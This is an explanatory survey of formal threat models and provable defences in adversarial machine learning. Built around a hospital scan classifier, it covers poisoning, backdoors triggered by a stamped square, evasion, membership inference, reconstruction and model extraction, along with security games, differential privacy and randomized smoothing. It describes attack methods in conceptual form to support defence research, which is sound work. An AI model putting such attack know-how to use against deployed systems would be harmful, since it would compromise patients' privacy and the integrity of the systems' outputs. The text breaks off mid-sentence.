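# Formal definitions of multiple adversaries in machine learning and the path to provable defences

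## What a formal definition of an attacker has to state

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, which exposes it to attacks that ordinary software does not face. Someone who can add records to the training data can change what the model learns. Someone who can send it inputs can search for ones it gets wrong, or use its answers to infer the data it was trained on. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and the defences against them. Most defences deal with one kind of attacker, but a system in use may face several, some of whom may be working together.

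Test accuracy can't show whether a model is secure, because it only estimates the average error over inputs that turn up by chance. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey common in security research), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) pointed out that a model can do very well on that average and still fail on inputs that chance rarely or never produces. An attacker looks for those inputs. Papernot and colleagues therefore measured security against a threat model, which is a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and limits. All the attackers that fit the statement make up the adversary class, and a theorem about a defence applies to that class. If the threat model is vague, nobody can tell which attackers the theorem covers.

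### A hospital classifier and its attackers

Suppose a hospital wants a model to label chest scans "tumour" or "no tumour". Forty clinics send it scans with diagnoses and patient records attached. The hospital trains a classifier on the pooled data and puts it behind a web page where anyone can upload a scan and read the answer.

Some attackers try to make a model give wrong answers. In evasion, the attacker alters an input at test time to cause an error. For example, a fraudster could add faint noise to a healthy scan until the model labels it "tumour", then file an insurance claim. In poisoning, the attacker alters or adds training data to make the model less accurate overall or to control its output on chosen cases. A clinic could do this by submitting scans of tumours labelled "no tumour". A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted before deployment, that a chosen trigger activates. The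 clinic might stamp a small white square on some of its scans and label them healthy, so that the trained model calls any scan with the square healthy but still reads ordinary scans correctly.

Other attacks target the data. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a given record was in the training set. If the set contains only patients with an infectious disease, membership reveals a patient's diagnosis. In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a patient's record and uses the model to fill in a missing field. Distribution inference reveals a property of the whole training set, such as the share of women in it. In data reconstruction, the attacker recovers training records from the finished model or from its gradients, the numbers that determine which way training adjusts the model. Model extraction targets the classifier instead of the data. For example, a rival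 firm could upload thousands of scans and train its own copy on the classifier's answers.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on predictive models by whether they compromise availability, integrity or privacy. Such taxonomies name attacks without specifying who carries them out. For example, "evasion" covers both a patient who can upload only one input and an engineer who has a copy of the model's weights.

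### What a vague claim leaves open

Suppose the hospital announces that its classifier "resists small changes" to a scan. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker by seven characteristics, and the announcement specifies almost none of them. The table lists the values each characteristic can take in *SoK*, with an attack that remains possible if the claim omits that characteristic.

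| Characteristic | Possible values | What an attacker could do if the claim omitted it |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Data owner, data provider, code provider, model provider, model trainer, model owner, service provider, client | A contractor who trains the model plants a backdoor, while the hospital's proof covers only members of the public |
| Objective | The eight attacks above, or discriminatory behaviour (different treatment of demographic groups) | A client who cannot flip a diagnosis finds out who was a patient |
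| Conduct | Honest-but-curious or malicious | A clinic forges records instead of sending real ones |
| Optimisation | Adaptive or non-adaptive | A client uses each answer to choose the next scan, and closes in on one that fails |
| Knowledge of the model | None, black-box, grey-box or white-box; the outputs may be a label, the top few scores or all scores | Someone with a leaked copy computes the most damaging change directly |
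| Interaction | No queries, one, a fixed number, or unlimited | A rival sends a million queries to a service that the hospital tested against a hundred |
| Knowledge of the data | None, or data with no, partial or full overlap with the training set; with or without the true answers | A clinic that knows part of the training set builds better imitations of the model to practise on |

An honest-but-curious attacker follows the assigned procedure but uses everything it can see, like a cloud company that hosts a classifier and quietly studies its logs. A malicious attacker may deviate from the procedure in any way. A black-box attacker can only query the model and see its answers. A grey-box attacker also knows the model's architecture and training configuration, and a white-box attacker has the parameters too.

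The word "adaptive" causes confusion because it is used in two ways. In much of the machine-learning literature, it describes an attacker who knows which defence is in place. Duddu and colleagues follow security research, which assumes that knowledge and calls an attacker adaptive if he revises his queries based on earlier answers. Under either usage, a defence that works only if attackers don't know about it does not count as secure.

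### Moves, odds and baselines

The seven characteristics describe a person. They do not settle who moves when, how much computing the attacker may use, what counts as winning, or how often he would win by luck. Cryptographers handle these with a security game: a step-by-step procedure between the system, which a "challenger" runs, and the attacker, with a rule for who wins. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, collected the games that researchers have written for privacy attacks on machine learning. Their running example, due to Yeom and colleagues, is membership inference. In hospital terms it goes like this:

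1. The challenger draws n patient records at random from the population. These are the training set.
2. The challenger tosses a fair coin. On heads it picks a record from the training set, and on tails it draws a fresh one from the population.
3. The challenger trains the classifier on the training set.
4. The attacker receives the classifier and the picked record, and also knows the training algorithm, the population distribution and n. He guesses the coin.

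A blind guess is right half the time, so a success rate means little until someone subtracts the baseline. The usual measure is the advantage:

Advantage = (Pr[attacker guesses right] − G) / (1 − G)

Here G is the success rate of someone who has the same background knowledge but no access to the model. If a fair coin decides the correct answer, G is 1/2, and an attacker who is right 75% of the time has an advantage of 0.5. Correcting for G matters more when one answer is common. If 90% of patients are non-smokers, an attacker who infers smoking status correctly for 92% of patients has an advantage of only (0.92 − 0.90)/0.10, or 0.2.

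A wrong baseline can make the game meaningless. Some published versions draw the coin's "tails" record only from outside the training set, and Salem and colleagues repeat a warning about this rule from Yeom and colleagues. If half of all records in the population are the same blank calibration image, a training set of any reasonable size will almost certainly contain it, so under this rule the image almost never appears as an outsider. An attacker who answers "member" for the blank image and "outsider" for anything else then has an advantage of nearly 1/2 without looking at the classifier, so no defence of the classifier could stop him.

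The order of moves determines whom the result protects. If the challenger picks the record at random, a low advantage protects the average patient. If the attacker picks it, he will pick an outlier, such as a patient with a very rare tumour whom the model can classify only because her record was in the training data. A low advantage then protects her as well. If the definition doesn't state who picks the record, the hospital's theorem may cover only the average patient while an attacker targets the outlier.

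An attack can expose some people even if it is barely better than guessing on average. Suppose it identifies 1% of the training patients with certainty and answers "outsider" for everybody else. If half the people tested are training patients, it is right 50.5% of the time and its advantage is 0.01, but in a training set of 10,000 it exposes 100 people. Some researchers therefore count an attacker who is reliably right about a few people as successful. The winning condition has to reflect the harm that matters. This is feasible for a scan classifier but much harder for a language model, because no formula identifies a harmful answer.

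Salem and colleagues note that most published games set no limit on the attacker's computing power. Theorems that hold without a limit are stronger, where they can be proved. A defence that relies on a limit, as encryption does, has to state it, because an attacker with unlimited time can try every key. The game itself can include a cap on queries by having the challenger stop answering after N questions.

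The hospital can now restate its announcement. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, write the evader's task as a maximisation: among all changes within a fixed size, find the one that makes the model's loss (its measure of error) largest. In the hospital's game, the hospital trains a classifier f on untampered data and publishes its weights. The challenger draws a scan x with true label y from the population. The attacker sees both, has unlimited computing power, and submits one altered scan x + c, in which no pixel has moved by more than a distance r. With pixel values between 0 and 1, r might be 2/255, two shades of grey in an ordinary digital image. The attacker wins if the classifier gives the wrong label. The claim becomes

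Pr over (x, y) [ f(x + c) ≠ y for some change c with every pixel change ≤ r ] ≤ 0.10

If the classifier errs on 4% of unaltered scans, an attacker who does nothing wins 4% of the time. Under the claim, the attacker's advantage is therefore at most (0.10 − 0.04)/0.96, or about 0.06.

The advantage of this version over "resists small changes" is that anyone can see what it leaves out, which makes it much easier to criticise. Rotating a scan by three degrees may look like a small change to a doctor, but it changes many pixels by more than r. The game also excludes a clinic that tampers with the training data and a fraudster who can choose which patient's scan to alter, since he will choose one from the unprotected 10%.

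### Proofs and certificates

A defence is provable if someone has proved an upper bound on the success of every attacker in the class. Salem and colleagues call a game p-resilient if every attacker's advantage in it is below p. Testing a defence against known attacks doesn't establish such a bound. If a red team tries twenty methods and the best wins 3% of the time, the strongest possible attacker wins at least 3% of the time and may win more often. A proof also limits attackers in the class who use methods that nobody has invented yet.

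In adversarial training, the hospital generates the most damaging altered scans it can find and trains the model to classify them correctly. This often helps, but it covers only the changes the search found, and a better search may find more damaging ones. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan distinguish this empirical robustness from certified robustness, which bounds the loss over every change within the allowed size. According to NIST, most defences in the field are still empirical, and the widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs like those modern cryptography often relies on. Theorems do exist for narrower claims, such as the one above about pixel changes.

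A theorem about every attacker must cover those that have an answer written into their program before the game starts. If the rules of the game fix the right answer in advance, one such attacker always wins trivially, and no defence can satisfy the theorem. Salem and colleagues point out that the secret must therefore involve something the game leaves undetermined, such as the coin.

Many proofs about altered inputs are certificates. A certificate is a proved bound, often for one prediction, on the attacks that cannot change the outcome. An example is a proof that no change of up to r per pixel alters the label of a particular scan. A procedure that issues certificates is sound if every certificate it issues is true, and complete if it issues one whenever the claim is true. A procedure that never certifies anything is sound but useless. Security still requires soundness, because a procedure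 that certifies everything is complete but dangerous, while a sound but incomplete procedure only leaves some true claims uncertified.

A sound procedure can fail to certify an input that is safe. Suppose a classifier computes two internal quantities, a and b, which both always equal the same input value, and the attacker can set that value anywhere between 0 and 1. The label stays the same as long as a − b + 0.5 is positive. Because a and b are equal, this expression is always 0.5, so the attacker cannot change the label. A fast checker that bounds a and b separately allows for a = 0 with b = 1, gets a worst case of −0.5, and does not certify the input. Tracking how the quantities depend on each other would fix this, but the computation required can rise steeply with the size of the network. Some methods estimate their bounds by random sampling, and these are sound only with a stated probability,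 such as 99.9%.

### Differential privacy

Certificates of this kind concern the model's answers. For the training records, the standard provable guarantee is differential privacy, a limit on how much one record can change the distribution of a computation's output. Let M be a training algorithm that uses randomness, and let D and D′ be any two training sets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set O of possible outcomes,

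Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the limit, and δ is a small allowance for failure. D and D′ can swap places, so the bound works in both directions. Suppose δ = 0 and an attacker would read some feature of the trained model as a sign that a certain patient was in the data. If the feature appears 1% of the time when she is absent, then it appears at most 1.1% of the time when she is present with ε = 0.1, and at most 2.7% with ε = 1. With ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, which is too large for the inequality to limit how often the feature appears. A hospital that advertises "differential privacy" without giving ε therefore tells its patients very little about how well their data is protected.

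In practice, the training algorithm usually adds calibrated noise to the gradients at each step. The inequality can also be stated as a game. The attacker chooses both training sets, and the challenger flips a coin to decide which one to train on. The attacker then tries to tell from the finished model which set was used. He knows every record except the one in question and has unlimited computing power.

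The definition should also state the unit of protection. If a patient has twelve scans in the training set and the guarantee covers single records, then with δ = 0 the limit for that patient is 12ε. NIST gives the example of a vendor who might guarantee that no one in a database can be re-identified. Its guidance for judging such claims is *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

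### Three guarantees against two attackers

So far each game has had one attacker. Now let clinic A belong to a class of poisoners, who may alter up to k training records, and let client B belong to a class of evaders, who may alter one scan by up to r per pixel. Let W be the event that either attacker meets their winning condition, and let p be the highest probability of W that the hospital will accept. "The hospital is protected against both" could mean any of the following.

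- Union guarantee: for every A, Pr[W] ≤ p when A acts and B does nothing; and for every B, Pr[W] ≤ p when B acts and A does nothing.
- Joint guarantee: for every pair (A, B), Pr[W] ≤ p when both act in the same run and exchange no messages during it.
- Joint guarantee against attackers who share information: for every pair (A, B), Pr[W] ≤ p when both act in the same run and each may pass on to the other whatever he has seen.

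Protection against attackers who share information implies the plain joint guarantee, because such attackers can ignore each other's messages. The joint guarantee implies the union guarantee if each class includes an attacker who does nothing. The converse of each implication is false.

A union guarantee may not protect against attackers who act together. Suppose the classifier reports a tumour when a scan scores 5 or above, and a certain patient's scan scores 10. The hospital has proved that no poisoning clinic can raise the threshold by more than 3, and that no evading client can lower a score by more than 3. If the clinic acts alone, the threshold rises to 8, and if the client acts alone, the score falls to 7. The model finds the tumour in either case. If both act, the score falls to 7 while the threshold rises to 8, and the model misses the tumour. Both proofs are correct, but they rely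 on the same margin of 5 between the original score and threshold. A union guarantee requires the larger of the two shifts to be no larger than that margin, while a joint guarantee requires the same of their sum.

Backdoors are a starker case because, according to NIST, they are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. A clinic that plants the white square in the training data doesn't affect ordinary scans, and a client who draws the square on a scan can't fool an honestly trained model. The hospital could therefore prove p = 0 against each of them alone, and the attack could still succeed every time they both act.

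The clinic and the client in this example need not communicate during the run, because the joint guarantee covers all pairs of attackers, including pairs that agreed on the white square beforehand. Sharing information during the run therefore adds something only when the information did not exist before the run began. Suppose that the hospital's server secretly picks one of 1,000 image filters each morning, and that for each filter there is one pattern that fools the classifier behind it. One client can query the service all day with test images but cannot alter a patient's scan. A second client can upload a single altered scan. If the two cannot communicate, the second client has to guess the filter and succeeds one day in 1,000. If the first client works out the filter from the service's answers and tells the second, the second succeeds every day. They could not have agreed on the right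 pattern in advance, because the server had not yet picked the filter.

Existing definitions contain parts of this. The collection by Salem and colleagues includes a game from Tramèr and colleagues in which one attacker adds records to the training set and a later attacker, who knows those records, queries the model. Duddu and colleagues define collusion as explicit coordination in which adversaries execute one attack and use its outcome to improve another. They tested five pairings experimentally but offer no theorem about them.

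Proofs can be simplified by treating two colluding attackers as one attacker with both roles and both sets of powers. Two attackers who share everything they see as soon as they see it can do no more than this merged attacker, so a guarantee against collusion becomes an ordinary guarantee over a larger class of attackers. But the merged attacker may be stronger than any real pair. For example, a clinic can tell a client which records it forged, but the client's queries come after training, too late to help the clinic choose its forgeries unless the hospital trains the model again.

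## Comparing privacy attackers through security games

Merging attackers into one is harder when they want different things. One may want to know who was a patient at the hospital, another whether a certain patient smokes, and a third what share of the patients are women. Salem and colleagues wrote such aims as games in a single notation, which lets researchers check whether a proof about one aim also holds for another. Their collection covers peer-reviewed work up to August 2022.

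### The membership game in six lines

The hospital's membership game has an equivalent form that is easier to compare with other games. D is the population of patients, n is the size of the training set, T is the training algorithm, and θ is the trained model.

1. S ~ Dⁿ⁻¹. The challenger draws n − 1 records independently from the population.
2. b ~ {0, 1}. The challenger tosses a fair coin.
3. z₀ ~ D. The challenger draws a record, z₀.
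4. z₁ ~ D. The challenger draws another record, z₁.
5. θ ← T(S ∪ {z_b}). The challenger adds z₀ to the training set if the coin shows 0, or z₁ if it shows 1, and trains the model.
6. guess ← A(T, D, n, θ, z₀). The attacker A sees the algorithm, the population, n, the model and z₀, and guesses the coin.

If the coin shows 0, z₀ is a training record. Otherwise, it is a record from the same population that was not used in training. The attacker's advantage is the rate at which they answer "member" for training records minus the rate at which they do so for the other records.

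Many variants differ by a single line. If the attacker can only query the model, line 6 gives him an oracle that answers his queries instead of giving him θ. If he can also poison the data, an extra line before line 5 lets him contribute records. The other four privacy games need larger changes.

| Game | Source of the other training records | Secret | What the attacker sees besides T and θ | Winning answer |
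|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Random draw from D | Whether z₀ or z₁ was added | D, n, z₀ | The coin |
| Attribute inference | Random draw from D | A missing field of z₀ | D, n, the rest of z₀ | The missing field |
| Data reconstruction | Fixed in advance | The added record z, drawn from a prior π | All the other records | A record within distance η of z |
| Distribution inference | All n records come from one of two populations, D₀ or D₁ | Which population it was | D₀, D₁, n | The coin |
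| Differential-privacy distinguishability | The attacker chooses them | Whether z₀ or z₁, both chosen by the attacker, was added | All the other records, z₀, z₁ | The coin |

In attribute inference, the attacker's advantage is his rate of correct guesses about members minus his rate about outsiders. This baseline is stricter than the one in the earlier smoking example, which subtracted only what the attacker could guess without the model. If the model has learned that a certain shadow on the lung usually means a smoker, the attacker can use that pattern equally well on outsiders, so his advantage is zero. People disagree about whether this kind of inference is a privacy breach. Salem and colleagues list a separate game for it, called model inversion, in which the challenger always draws the record from the population.

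In data reconstruction, the prior π describes how likely each record was before the attacker saw the model. A training pipeline is (η, γ)-robust if no attacker gets within η of the missing record with probability above γ, whatever the other records are.

### Turning one attacker into another

Suppose the hospital has proved that its classifier resists membership inference, and a patient asks whether it also hides her smoking status. A membership attacker can use any attribute attacker who infers smoking status. The membership attacker removes the smoking field from z₀, then gives the attribute attacker the model and the rest of the record. If the attribute attacker's guess matches the true field, the membership attacker answers "member", and otherwise "outsider".

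He therefore answers "member" exactly as often as the attribute attacker is right, both for members and for outsiders, so the two advantages are equal. If the hospital has shown that no membership attacker has an advantage above 0.05, no attribute attacker can have one either, because he could be turned into a membership attacker with the same advantage.

Such a conversion is a reduction. In general, game G₁ reduces to game G₂ with constant c > 0 if for every attacker A on G₂ there is an attacker B on G₁ with

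Adv_G₁(B) ≥ c · Adv_G₂(A)

A proof that every attacker's advantage in G₁ is below p then also shows that every attacker's advantage in G₂ is below p/c. In the smoking example, G₁ is membership inference, G₂ is attribute inference and c is 1, so the bound is p in both games.

The opposite conversion, from a membership attacker to an attribute inference attacker, reduces the advantage. Suppose a record is missing one field, which has m possible values. The attribute inference attacker fills in a value at random and uses the membership attacker to test whether the completed record was in the training set. If the test is positive, he submits that value. Since he fills in the right value only one time in m, his advantage is 1/m of the membership attacker's. With ten possible values, a proved bound of 0.01 on attribute inference gives a bound of only 0.1 on membership inference.

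This loss can make a reduction useless. Salem and colleagues prove a similar result for data reconstruction, where the attacker has to guess the whole record and c is one divided by the number of possible records. Even if the records are black-and-white images of 8 by 8 pixels, there are 2⁶⁴ possible records, or about 18 billion billion. An advantage can never exceed 1, so the reduction would limit the membership advantage only if the hospital pushed the reconstruction advantage below one in 18 billion billion.

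Differential-privacy distinguishability is the most useful game to start from because its attacker has so much freedom. To use a membership attacker, the distinguisher draws the n − 1 records and both candidates at random, as the challenger would, and passes the model and z₀ to the membership attacker. The membership attacker then plays exactly its usual game, so c = 1. By the smoking argument, the same proof covers attribute inference.

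Building a distinguisher from a reconstruction attack takes more work. The distinguisher draws two candidates from the prior, runs the attack, and picks the candidate closer to the attack's output. If the candidates lie within 2η of each other, it guesses at random instead. Salem and colleagues show that an attacker who reconstructs with probability γ ≥ 1/2 yields a distinguisher with advantage at least 2α(γ − 1/2), where α is the smallest probability, over all possible records, that a fresh draw from the prior lies more than 2η from the record.

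For example, suppose the missing scan is equally likely to be any of ten very different scans, so that α is 0.9. If no distinguisher has an advantage above 0.1, the reduction limits reconstruction to about 56%, which is weak when blind guessing succeeds 10% of the time. A direct calculation gives a much tighter limit. The bound of 0.1 means that swapping one training scan for another changes the probability of any particular guess by at most 0.1, and averaging over the ten scans limits reconstruction to 19%. Most of the apparent risk therefore comes from the reduction, so a hospital that relied on it would underestimate its defence.

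### Attacks that a proof does not cover

A training pipeline that resists every attacker in one game but fails in the other is enough to show that no reduction exists. Salem and colleagues use a very simple "model", which in a hospital would be a published count of smokers among n patients, each of whom smokes with probability 1/2. They prove that no membership attacker has an advantage above 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 patients. With that many patients, the count typically varies by chance by about 50 in either direction, while one patient changes it by at most 1.

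A distinguisher chooses the other 9,999 records, so he can subtract their total from the published count to learn the last patient's status. This gives him an advantage of 1. As n grows, the membership advantage shrinks towards zero while the distinguisher's stays at 1, so there is no constant c for which the distinguisher's advantage is at most c times the membership advantage for every n.

The same subtraction works for reconstruction, because the reconstruction attacker in this game knows all the other records. The membership attacker does not, so reconstruction can succeed even when membership inference fails. If the membership attacker also knows those records and the two candidates for the remaining one, the reduction works again, and reconstructing the correct candidate with probability γ gives a membership advantage of at least 2γ − 1. Whether a developer can infer resistance to reconstruction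 from resistance to membership inference therefore depends on what the membership attacker knew.

None of the other proofs, including those for differential privacy, protect against distribution inference. Suppose the hospital adds random noise to its count of smokers. Noise with a standard deviation of about 10 is enough for differential privacy with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, however many patients there are. With 10,000 patients, the count would be near 4,000 if 40% of the population smoked and near 6,000 if 60% did. The noise hides each patient's contribution but is far too small to hide the difference between the populations. Salem and colleagues credit Ateniese and colleagues with noticing this in practice, in a differentially private classifier of network traffic that still revealed whether its training data included traffic from Google.

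Hiding a property of the population doesn't protect individuals either. If all the scans came from one manufacturer's machines, the hospital could delete the manufacturer's name and publish everything else. If the remaining data were unrelated to the manufacturer, nobody could infer the name, but anyone could look up a patient.

| Proof against | Also covers | Does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Attribute inference, without loss | Reconstruction, distribution inference, distinguishability |
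| Attribute inference | Membership inference, with a loss of a factor m | Reconstruction, distribution inference, distinguishability |
| Data reconstruction | Membership and attribute inference, with a loss of a factor equal to the number of possible records | Distribution inference, distinguishability |
| Distinguishability | Membership and attribute inference, without loss; reconstruction, with the loss described above | Distribution inference |
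| Distribution inference | None of the others | The other four |

The reductions convert one attacker at a time. Duddu and colleagues note that these comparisons leave out collusion. The games also run sequentially, which Salem and colleagues acknowledge makes them a poor fit for systems where many parties compute in parallel, such as clinics training a shared model on their own machines.

### Who picks the record, and whether records are independent

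The outlier with a very rare tumour is much easier to expose if line 3 lets the attacker pick the record. Suppose one patient in 100,000 has the tumour, and a model trained on 1,000 patients' records reveals only whether any of them had it. If the challenger draws z₀ at random, no attacker has an advantage above 0.0001. If the attacker picks a patient with the tumour, the model reveals whether her record was in the training set unless someone else in the set has the tumour. That happens about 1% of the time, so the attacker's advantage is about 0.99.

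Line 1 also assumes that the records are independent draws from one population. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020) argue in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* that real training sets often violate this assumption. Their game has K hospitals, each with its own population. The challenger picks one hospital at random and draws the whole training set from it. Members come from that training set, and outsiders from a different hospital.

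The usual bounds from differential privacy do not apply to this game. Differential privacy limits the effect of one record, but moving to another hospital changes all n records. In an extreme case, where every patient of a hospital has the same record, the limit on the ratio of probabilities grows from e^ε to e^(nε). With ε = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the limit is e^1000, which is too large to be useful. Humphries and colleagues stress that differential privacy still provides the guarantee in its definition, but that this guarantee does not cover this game.

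Humphries and colleagues also trained small neural networks on six real datasets and ran standard membership attacks, none of which was designed to exploit dependence. In one test, they sorted US census records into two clusters of similar people, then used one cluster as members (the training data) and the other as non-members. The attacks came close to a perfect advantage for ε of 1 or more. That split was artificial, but the effect also appeared with natural splits. On heart-disease records from institutions in Cleveland, Hungary, Switzerland and Long Beach, the attack worked much better when all members came from one institution than when they shuffled the records. The increase was smaller for Texas hospital records split by health region.

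Another of their census tests casts doubt on whether these attacks detect membership at all. The attacks treat a low error on a record as a sign that the model trained on it. When men made up at least three quarters of the training set, the attacks' advantage could be negative, because women's incomes were easier to predict and the model did better on records outside the training set. When the training set was all women, a model trained with very strict differential privacy (ε = 0.01) leaked about as much as a model trained on a balanced set without differential privacy.

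Salem and colleagues explain this with a proof that adds an intermediate game, in which the challenger replaces the training record with a newly sampled patient's record from the same hospital. An attacker who does worse after the replacement was using membership within that hospital. Any remaining advantage comes from recognising which hospital supplied the data, which is distribution inference. The advantage in the game of Humphries and colleagues is therefore at most the largest membership advantage within one hospital plus the largest distribution-inference advantage between two hospitals. Differential privacy limits only the membership advantage.

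An attacker who only recognises the hospital would label its patients as members even if they had never contributed a scan. The game never penalises this mistake, because all its non-members come from other hospitals. Identifying the hospital can still harm patients if everyone knows it trains on all its records, but preventing that would require hiding all the hospital's patients, which is much harder than hiding one.

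### Model extraction and noisy answers

These tables have no row for model extraction, which Salem and colleagues leave out because a copy of a model does not directly reveal training data. In the five games above, the attacker receives θ at the end anyway, so he does not need to extract the model.

A proof that a model resists membership inference does not show that it resists model extraction, or vice versa. Suppose a hospital scores scans with a secret linear formula in d measurements, chosen without using any patient data. The formula leaks nothing about any patient, but a rival can recover it exactly with d well-chosen queries. Suppose instead that a service reports full confidence for each training scan and a separate, arbitrary but fixed, lower number for each other scan. An attacker can tell with one query whether a scan was in the training set, but would have to query every possible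 scan to copy the service.

Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) formalise extraction in a framework called Model Privacy. The defender holds a function f*, and the attacker sends n queries X₁, …, Xₙ. For each query the defender returns f*(Xᵢ) + eᵢ, where a defence mechanism M chooses the perturbation eᵢ. The attacker fits a copy f̂ to the answers. The privacy level of M is

PL(M) = inf over attacks, sup over f* in F, of E[ℓ(f*, f̂)]

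where F is a class of functions that contains the defender's, and ℓ measures the distance between the copy and the original. An attack consists of a way of choosing queries and an algorithm for learning from the answers. Honest users also receive the perturbed answers, so the framework compares defences with the same utility loss U, which is the average error that the perturbation causes for those users.

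The order of "inf" and "sup" limits what the definition guarantees. A privacy level of 0.2 means that every attack in the class has an error of about 0.2 or more on some function in F, but not necessarily on the hospital's own classifier. Some such limit is unavoidable, because an attacker could have f* written into his program.

Wang and colleagues first consider attackers who use nearest-neighbour averaging, which predicts a value from the answers to similar queries. For a function of one input whose output changes at most in proportion to the change in input, the attacker's squared error after n queries shrinks at least as fast as 1/n² without a defence. If the defender adds independent random noise with variance U, the error shrinks like (U/n)^(2/3), because averaging cancels the noise. If the defender adds the same constant to every answer, the error stays near U however many queries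 the attacker sends. With a thousand times more queries, the error falls by a factor of about a million without a defence, about a hundred with independent noise, and not at all with the constant. Against these attackers, no defence with the same utility loss does better than adding the same constant to every answer by more than a constant factor.

However, an attacker who knows the constant, or has a few true answers to compare, can subtract it. Wang and colleagues also prove a result that covers every learning algorithm, including those designed with the defence in mind, provided the attacker sends random queries in one batch. The defender adds noise that is correlated over long stretches of queries, and the correlation between answers k places apart falls off like k^(−γ). The attacker still succeeds eventually but needs far more queries. For γ = 0.2, sending a thousand times more queries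 reduces the error about fourfold.

The hospital's classifier returns labels, and independent noise is even less useful for these. Wang and colleagues show that randomly flipping a fixed share of the labels, below one half, leaves the error of a copied linear classifier on the order of 1/n, the same order as with no defence. They also prove that shifting the decision boundary by a constant keeps the error on the order of U against any algorithm that outputs a linear classifier of the same class.

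That last result protects fewer classifiers than it seems to. Suppose a scan has two measurements between 0 and 1, and the true rule is "tumour" if x₁ ≥ x₂. The defended service answers "tumour" if x₁ + 0.1 ≥ x₂, which is wrong for 9.5% of uniformly random queries. Every classifier in the class has a boundary through the origin, so an attacker who knows this can fit the shifted line, move it back to the origin and recover the true rule. The theorem still holds because the class also contains classifiers that answer "no tumour" only in a thin wedge along one edge of the square. The shift can erase the wedge, and then an attacker can't tell from the answers where it was.

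Defences can do more if the defender knows the attacker's method. Wang and colleagues propose a defence against attackers who fit polynomials. It computes the perturbations from the whole batch of queries, so that the polynomial that best fits the answers has too high a degree and predicts badly elsewhere. Under their assumptions, the attacker's error can grow without limit relative to the honest users' loss.

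They also tested a hate-speech detector trained on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments. Without a defence, an attacker could make a copy with 90% of the detector's performance using 1,000 queries, which would cost $10 at a cent each. Randomly shuffling some answers barely slowed the attacker. A defence that pushed every answer towards the most common class among the queries worked much better, leaving copies that labelled almost everything as one class. But this defence adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of each answer, so an attacker who knows the amount can undo it exactly. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence about attackers who know the defence, though it is good evidence about those who use the answers uncorrected.

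The two formalisms can be partly combined. The oracle in a privacy game can alter its answers, so it can include any mechanism M. Salem and colleagues treat a successful extraction as a change from query access to full access, so a membership bound for attackers who hold θ also covers attackers who first copy the model. Wang and colleagues suggest extending their framework to training data by changing what ℓ measures, but give no theorem for this.

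One could also write extraction as a game in which the challenger trains θ on random data, answers N queries through M, and compares the attacker's copy with θ. A lower bound on the average error in that game would imply one on the privacy level, since the worst function in a class is at least as hard to copy as the average one, but the reverse does not follow. A large average error would not protect patients either, because a copy can be poor on most scans and still reproduce the model's answer on the one scan a membership attacker cares about. A theorem covering both attackers would have to limit both what the answers reveal about each record and how closely the copy matches θ overall.

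## One guarantee for several kinds of change to the input

It is easier to cover several attackers with one guarantee when they share a goal. Every evader wants a wrong label, and evaders with the same knowledge differ only in the changes they may make to the input. *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) describes an evader by the set N(x) of all inputs he can submit in place of x. If one evader's set always contains another's, a bound on the classifier's error against the first also holds against the second. A hospital that worries about several evaders can therefore prove one theorem about the union of their sets, whereas a proof for only one set may cover very little of another.

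### Three ways to measure a change

Suppose a scan has only four pixels, with values between 0 and 1, and the attacker adds c₁, c₂, c₃ and c₄ to them. Researchers usually measure the size of the change in one of three ways:

- l₁ is the sum of the absolute changes, |c₁| + |c₂| + |c₃| + |c₄|.
- l₂ is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(c₁² + c₂² + c₃² + c₄²).
- l∞ ("l-infinity") is the largest single change.

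| Change | l₁ | l₂ | l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel by 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| All four pixels by 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| All four pixels by 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

All three belong to the lₚ family, (Σ|cᵢ|^p)^(1/p) with p ≥ 1, where l∞ is the limit as p grows. The set of all changes up to a given size is called a ball, and that size is its radius. In the hospital's earlier claim, the changes of at most r per pixel form an l∞ ball of radius r.

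An l₁ limit suits an attacker who changes a few pixels a lot, and an l∞ limit suits one who spreads faint noise everywhere. The difference between the two limits grows with the size of the image. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 numbers. An attacker with an l₁ budget of 1 can use all of it by changing one number from 0 to 1. An attacker with an l∞ budget of 8/255 can't change any number that much, but can shift all 3,072 at once, for a total l₁ change of about 96.

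### Randomized smoothing

For l₂ changes there is a certificate that works with any classifier, however large. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest version of it, after Lecuyer and colleagues had derived a weaker one from differential privacy. In the hospital it would work like this:

1. The hospital picks a classifier f and a noise level σ.
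2. To label a scan x, it makes many copies and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy.
3. It runs f on all the copies and reports the most common label. This vote is the smoothed classifier, g.
4. From the votes it computes a lower bound p on the probability that f gives the winning label to a noisy copy.
5. If there are two classes and p is above 1/2, no change with an l₂ size below R alters the label that g gives, where

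R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.84, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 0.99, so the radius is about 0.50.

The proof looks for the worst classifier that fits what the hospital knows. The noisy copies form a cloud around x, and all the hospital knows about f is that it answers "tumour" on at least 84% of the cloud. An attacker who adds a change δ moves the centre of the cloud to x + δ. Cohen and colleagues show that "tumour" loses the most votes if f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with all the "no tumour" answers on the far side. The share of "tumour" votes then falls to

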